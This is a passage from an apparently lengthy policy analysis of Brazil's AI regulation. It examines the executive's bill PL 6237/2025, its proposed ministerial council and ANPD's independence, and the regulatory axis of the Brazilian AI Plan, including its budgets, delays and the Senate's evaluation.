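PL 6237/2025 names only one ministry, Foreign Affairs, which would coordinate Brazil's position in international discussions. A later regulation would set which ministries sit on the CBIA.

MCTI has a good claim to a seat on the CBIA. It coordinates the national AI plan, and article 2 would have the CBIA promote research, technological autonomy and projects that match the priorities of science and innovation policy. The promotion clauses also overlap with the work of MCTI's funding agencies. But MGI, Justice, Finance, Industry, Foreign Affairs and the Casa Civil all have claims too, as would the digital ministry that Lula has considered creating, and there are at most five seats. MCTI might instead join the SIA as one of the bodies that carry out AI policy, with no vote on the CBIA's guidelines.

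Even so, MCTI could gain more from this bill than from the Senate's version, which has no ministerial council.

Three ministers signed the copy of the explanatory memorandum that Marques Junior attached to his request: Esther Dweck of MGI, Sidônio Palmeira of Social Communication (Secom) and Ricardo Lewandowski of Justice. Luciana Santos, the MCTI minister, did not. Her missing signature is weak evidence about her ministry's view. According to the memorandum, the signatories represented various federal bodies working on AI whose talks led to the bill, and MCTI may well have been one of those bodies. Some pages also carry the number of an earlier memorandum, so there may have been another version, and the Chamber's official file could contain further signatures.

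The signatures do suggest that other ministries led the work, the same three that had spoken most about the risk rules.

### Should ministers sit above the regulator?

The case for the CBIA is that AI policy involves choices that ANPD, as a regulator, has no mandate to make, such as whether Brazil should build its own models or how to retrain workers. Ministers can make these choices, and they answer to an elected president. In the memorandum, the three ministers argued that the state had to coordinate its bodies to both promote AI and limit its harms. A council could also set guidelines for overlapping powers, which would help with the disputes that worried Palma.

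The main objection is that ministers would supervise the policy of an agency that has to check on their own ministries. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, reported on 23 November that 78 public bodies were running more than 300 AI systems and developing another 600, while the executive had yet to formalise a general policy for governing them. The figures came from Dweck, one of the bill's signatories. For high-risk AI in the public sector, article 5 specifically empowers ANPD to request information about training data and issue recommendations, but does not mention orders or fines.

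Ministers could also weaken the rules without interfering in any single case. Article 9 lets regulators relax or waive companies' duties, but they must follow the CBIA's guidelines. A minister who wanted to help a favoured industry could push for generous exemptions in those guidelines. ANPD might have one seat against five, and the bill lets the council write its own internal rules. Other regulators would have the same problem, including the central bank, which has had formal autonomy since 2021.

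Data Privacy Brasil's legal opinion is about the Senate's version, so it is not a response to the CBIA, but one of Palma's proposals would help here. She wanted "guidelines" in PL 2338/2023 to mean non-binding recommendations. If the CBIA's guidelines worked this way, ministers could set out a national policy and ANPD could depart from it when the law or the evidence required. Under PL 6237/2025, however, regulators would be expected to implement the guidelines. An amendment making them advisory would keep most of the benefits of coordination and remove much of the threat to independence.

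CGI.br took no side on the council. It noted that the executive's version puts the CBIA at the top, and welcomed both designs as diverse and collaborative. It mainly asked for a seat on CRIA, because it already produces research on AI, holds public debates and trains people in internet governance. The request is reasonable, but it also gave CGI.br a reason to stay on good terms with the bill's authors.

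An independent regulator also achieves little if it rarely finishes its cases. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reported that the agency's first president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, was leaving with 28 sanction cases unresolved, 78% of the total. Important rules under the data protection law were also pending. Still, his tenure shows that fixed terms can protect a regulator, since Bolsonaro appointed him in 2020 and he stayed for six years, most of them under Lula.

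ANPD is trying to build its technical capacity without waiting for Congress. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency's innovation laboratory is setting up an AI centre to train specialists and provide the infrastructure for examining AI systems. ANPD can already use this expertise where AI involves personal data, but it would need much more to become the residual regulator for everything else.

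### The executive's bill in 2026

PL 6237/2025 made little visible progress in 2026. *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital legislation, listed no step after the bill's introduction as of mid-2026. In May, an opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) predicted that the Chamber would take up the bill alongside PL 2338/2023, but Congress then postponed the vote on PL 2338/2023. Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, was still attending events on AI governance on 25 November, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum* (2026).

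It is unclear whether the Chamber has attached the executive's bill (PL 6237/2025) to the Senate's (PL 2338/2023). If it has, Ribeiro could reconcile the two designs in a single report. Deputies may amend a president's bill if they stay on its subject and do not increase spending, so they could in principle keep ANPD's powers and drop the CBIA. If the bills move separately, PL 6237/2025 will still have to pass both houses, and the duties in PL 2338/2023 could become law before the body meant to enforce them has a secure legal basis. Like PL 2338/2023, the executive's bill will survive the end of the legislature, because the Chamber's rules also preserve bills proposed by other branches of government.

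## The AI plan's regulatory axis and the bill

MCTI's largest piece of AI policy is the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), a plan to invest about R$23 billion from 2024 to 2028. One of its five axes, Axis 5, supports the regulation and governance of AI, but the ministry did not use it to say what PL 2338/2023 should contain.

### How the plan came about

On 7 March 2024 Lula asked the National Science and Technology Council for an AI plan. The president chairs this council, which brings together ministers, scientists and business representatives. According to MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the official English edition of the final plan, the ministry's executive secretariat led the working group that coordinated the drafting. The Casa Civil, MGI, the Justice Ministry, the National Confederation of Industry and academics took part.

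Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) describes six workshops with 300 participants, including regulators, and more than 30 meetings with individual institutions. The full council met to consider the proposal on 29 July. MundoCoop reported that Lula received the plan on 30 July at the opening of the national science conference. The final version took almost another year. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a 16 June notice from an AI institute linked to one of MCTI's research units, described it as recently published.

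The money divides as follows:

| Part of the plan | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact projects | R$435 million | 2% |
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25% |
| Axis 2: public awareness, education and training | R$1.15 billion | 5% |
| Axis 3: AI in public services | R$1.76 billion | 8% |
| Axis 4: AI in business | R$13.79 billion | 60% |
| Axis 5: support for regulation and governance | R$103.25 million | 0.45% |

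Comparing Axis 5's small budget with the whole plan is a little unfair, because guides and studies cost much less than hardware, and more than half of the R$23 billion is credit that borrowers must repay. A single supercomputer in Axis 1 has a budget about 17 times that of the whole regulatory axis. Without the credit, Axis 5 makes up about 1% of the plan. If the ministry spent the axis's budget of roughly R$20 million a year, it could fund a respectable research programme.

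### The five actions

Congress was still debating PL 2338/2023 when the plan was written. The plan said that Brazil meanwhile had to build public trust, set suitable standards and offer guidance without a specific law. It aimed to make Brazil a world reference in AI regulation, with a model that other developing countries would adopt.

Axis 5 has five actions, numbered 50 to 54. The budgets and deadlines below come from the July 2024 proposal. Most of the money would be grants from the FNDCT, the national science and technology fund.

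| Action | Purpose | Budget and source | Deadline | Last known progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50. Guides to responsible AI | Adapt global standards to Brazil and build trust | R$0.5 million, Justice Ministry | First guide in 3 months, public-sector guide in 6 | Guides for the public sector ready by October 2025 |
| 51. National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | Study the risks, safety and transparency of AI | R$40 million, FNDCT | Centre in 120 days, first study 6 months later | No sign of an opening |
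| 52. Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) | Collect data and indicators on AI in Brazil | R$11.75 million, FNDCT and CGI.br | Launch in 30 days | Launched in September 2024 |
| 53. Support network for AI governance | Build Brazilian expertise and depend less on outsiders | R$26 million, FNDCT and Education Ministry | 12 months | Awaiting FNDCT approval in August 2025 |
| 54. Support network for international debate | Prepare researchers and technical staff for global forums | R$25 million, FNDCT | 12 months | Awaiting FNDCT approval in August 2025 |

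The proposal assigned the cost of the guides to the Justice Ministry, but MGI ended up coordinating them. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides that MCTI director Valadares prepared for the Chamber in August 2025, summarises one on generative AI. According to that guide, officials should keep sensitive information out of their prompts, consider how others might use their questions, and remember that the answers can mislead. This advice is sensible for a civil servant using a chatbot but would be less useful to a company that builds hiring software.

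CGI.br, the internet steering committee, set up the observatory and launched it close to the deadline. A budget table the government published on gov.br in April 2025 lists R$12 million for the observatory but no FNDCT grant, so CGI.br may be paying for most of it. The observatory tracks how Brazilians use and develop AI and has no supervisory role.

The transparency centre matters most for the bill, because its research is meant to make AI systems easier to audit and evaluate. It was due to open by the end of November 2024. The April 2025 table still listed R$40 million for it, all from the FNDCT. In August, Valadares included it among the highlights of Axis 5, but not among the actions MCTI had delivered or was about to launch. None of these documents names an institution to run it.

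The April table also renamed action 53 "Programa Política com Ciência" ("Politics with Science", though *política* can also mean policy). It listed a budget of R$25 million for that action, entirely from the FNDCT, and R$24 million for action 54. According to the August slides, MCTI would launch both networks in the second half of 2025, once the fund's annual investment plan was approved.

It is unclear whether the centre or either network existed by late 2026. Brazil remained active internationally, and IIA-LNCC reported that Rio de Janeiro had hosted the Global Partnership on AI's 2026 innovation workshop. But Brazil could have hosted it without the network operating 54.

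Someone reading only the final plan would not know that the centre was late. Its drafters promised specific goals with deadlines for each action, but the annex on Axis 5 gives no deadlines or individual budgets.

### Fernandes's account

Luis Fernandes, MCTI's executive secretary, was acting minister when he addressed the Senate's science committee on 22 October 2025, at a hearing requested and chaired by Marcos Pontes. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Fernandes said that the PBIA did not define rules on regulation and governance because the subject was before Congress, where the Senate had already voted. The plan instead identified technical support that the science and technology field could offer.

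Fernandes said the guides and the observatory were finished. He said MCTI was waiting for the Chamber to approve the law before expanding the plan's support for regulation and governance. He did not mention the transparency centre or the networks by name.

Two months earlier, Valadares had instead attributed the networks' delay to the FNDCT's investment plan. Both reasons may be true, since the ministry could need the fund's approval to start the networks and want the law before doing more. But budget approval normally takes months, and the Chamber had still not voted on the bill more than a year after Fernandes spoke.

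The rest of the PBIA was already going ahead. Fernandes told the same hearing that Finep and the development bank BNDES had provided R$5.7 billion in credit for companies' AI projects. He also thanked Congress for a law that protects the FNDCT from spending freezes, and said the fund supplied about two thirds of the plan's money. The ministry therefore had a fairly secure source of funds for the centre and the networks.

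### What the ministry could do without a law

Most of Axis 5 needs no AI law. MCTI can fund research on bias in hiring software, as it funds research in other fields. The guides are voluntary, and the observatory can publish indicators under any legal framework. The two networks would mainly bring experts together. Even the centre could begin as a research body, testing systems whose developers cooperate or whose code is open.

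The centre needs the law for work that involves compulsion. Until the bill becomes law, it gives the centre no power to make a company hand over training data, and the centre's methods would have no official status in the impact assessments that article 25 requires. The SIA would also have to exist before anyone could decide how the centre should work with ANPD and the sectoral authorities.

There is a reasonable argument for delaying some of the remaining work. If the centre wrote a detailed assessment method around the Senate's text and the Chamber then changed the high-risk list, researchers would have to redo part of it. But a study of how often a diagnostic system misses tumours in Black patients would be useful whatever the Chamber decided, and a general method could be adapted later. If the centre had opened on time, it could already have a draft of the official assessment method that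 MGI wants.

The PBIA is funding systems that the bill would probably treat as high-risk. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia proposal allocated R$60 million to AI for diagnosing strokes, pneumonia, breast cancer and other conditions in the public health system. The project was to start in five pilot hospitals in the first year and reach 20 in the second. Its budget was larger than that of the centre meant to study AI's risks, and its timetable did not depend on Congress.

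Health and data protection rules already apply to the project, and its developers may well test it carefully. Under the final plan, those responsible for immediate-impact projects should also consider privacy, security and possible bias. But if PL 2338/2023 passes, hospitals may have to add documentation and impact assessments for software they already use. ITS Rio's count of extra duties suggests this could happen often in health.

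### Should the plan have taken a position?

The case for deferring to Congress is fairly strong. Under Brazil's constitution, a ministry cannot impose new duties on companies through an investment plan. When the council received the proposal in July 2024, senators were still rewriting the bill, and a separate MCTI list of high-risk uses could have been out of date by December. A Senado Federal document from around mid-2025 accepted a similar division of labour, in which the bill would set rules for all AI initiatives in Brazil while MCTI carried out its strategy and plan as the Chamber deliberated.

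MCTI might also favour light rules for AI projects because it funds them and wants them to succeed. The ministries behind the plan disagreed about the bill, as MGI's and Secom's later proposals showed. A common position might have taken months to negotiate or been too vague to help.

The stated aim of Axis 5 includes protecting information integrity, copyright and workers, which were all contentious in Congress, so the criticism that the plan has no regulatory direction is only partly right. But the plan does not specify what the law should require in any of these areas. For example, none of the axis's five actions deals with human review of automated dismissals, a question that Gomes later left to the executive.

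The criticism is much stronger for the government's own projects. MCTI could have left companies' duties to Congress and still made an impact assessment a condition of PBIA funding for systems that affect people's health or access to benefits. This would have given the government practical experience with the bill's main tool before the bill became law. It would also have slowed some projects, which may be why a plan that promised quick results did not include it.

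The executive as a whole stopped deferring to Congress less than seven weeks after Fernandes's testimony, when Lula submitted PL 6237/2025. Article 3 of the bill would let federal bodies support infrastructure for assessing the safety and transparency of AI, which is close to the purpose of the missing centre. MCTI already has a budget line for this work.

### The Senate's evaluation

Pontes used the 2025 hearings to evaluate the EBIA and the PBIA as one national policy. The result, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (December 2025), applies nine criteria, from clear objectives to accountability. Pontes found that the policy partly met eight and fell short on the ninth, risk management and internal control, because it had no systematic method for handling risks and no contingency plans for serious failures.

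Pontes also found that the lack of a law weakened the policy. The strategy and the plan rest on administrative acts, which a later government can easily change. He thought this left companies and local governments without the clear rules they needed to invest. He said passing PL 2338/2023 was urgent, provided that it balanced the protection of rights with scientific freedom. In 2024 he had wanted more time before the Senate voted.

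Pontes was not a neutral judge of his own strategy or of his opponents' plan, but he criticised both for lacking measurable targets and a baseline. The final version of the PBIA does lack such targets, although the July 2024 proposal had set many. He also noted that nobody had formally divided up responsibilities, and a R$40 million centre with no named host is one example.

One of the evaluation's stated aims was to analyse how far the strategy and plan converge with PL 2338/2023, but its analysis of this is thin. Pontes concluded that both should be consistent with the future law, to avoid overlapping rules and gaps, but he did not compare particular actions with particular articles. He listed Axis 5 without examining its five actions, so he did not address why the transparency centre had not opened.

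Pontes drafted six non-binding recommendations to the president. They include a public panel of indicators, a permanent interministerial body to coordinate AI policy, and additional rules on algorithmic audits and impact assessments. He did not make these rules conditional on the bill. His proposal goes further than Fernandes's position, because it would have the executive act on a central part of the bill's subject while Congress was still deciding.

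Another of Pontes's suggestions could make up for the missing centre. MCTI, CGI.br and the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP already support ten applied AI research centres, and he proposed that these independently check compliance with the future law and help develop tools for impact assessment. This would be quicker than building a new institution. But companies help fund the centres, so rules on conflicts of interest would need to follow Senado Federal's evaluation before a centre could audit its own sponsors.

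The proposed interministerial body would also overlap with an existing one. Valadares had described a working group of 15 federal bodies, coordinated by MCTI, that monitors the PBIA and proposes changes to it. Pontes wanted clearer decision-making powers than the existing arrangements provided. The group's membership is also a problem because it includes five funding and research bodies but not ANPD.
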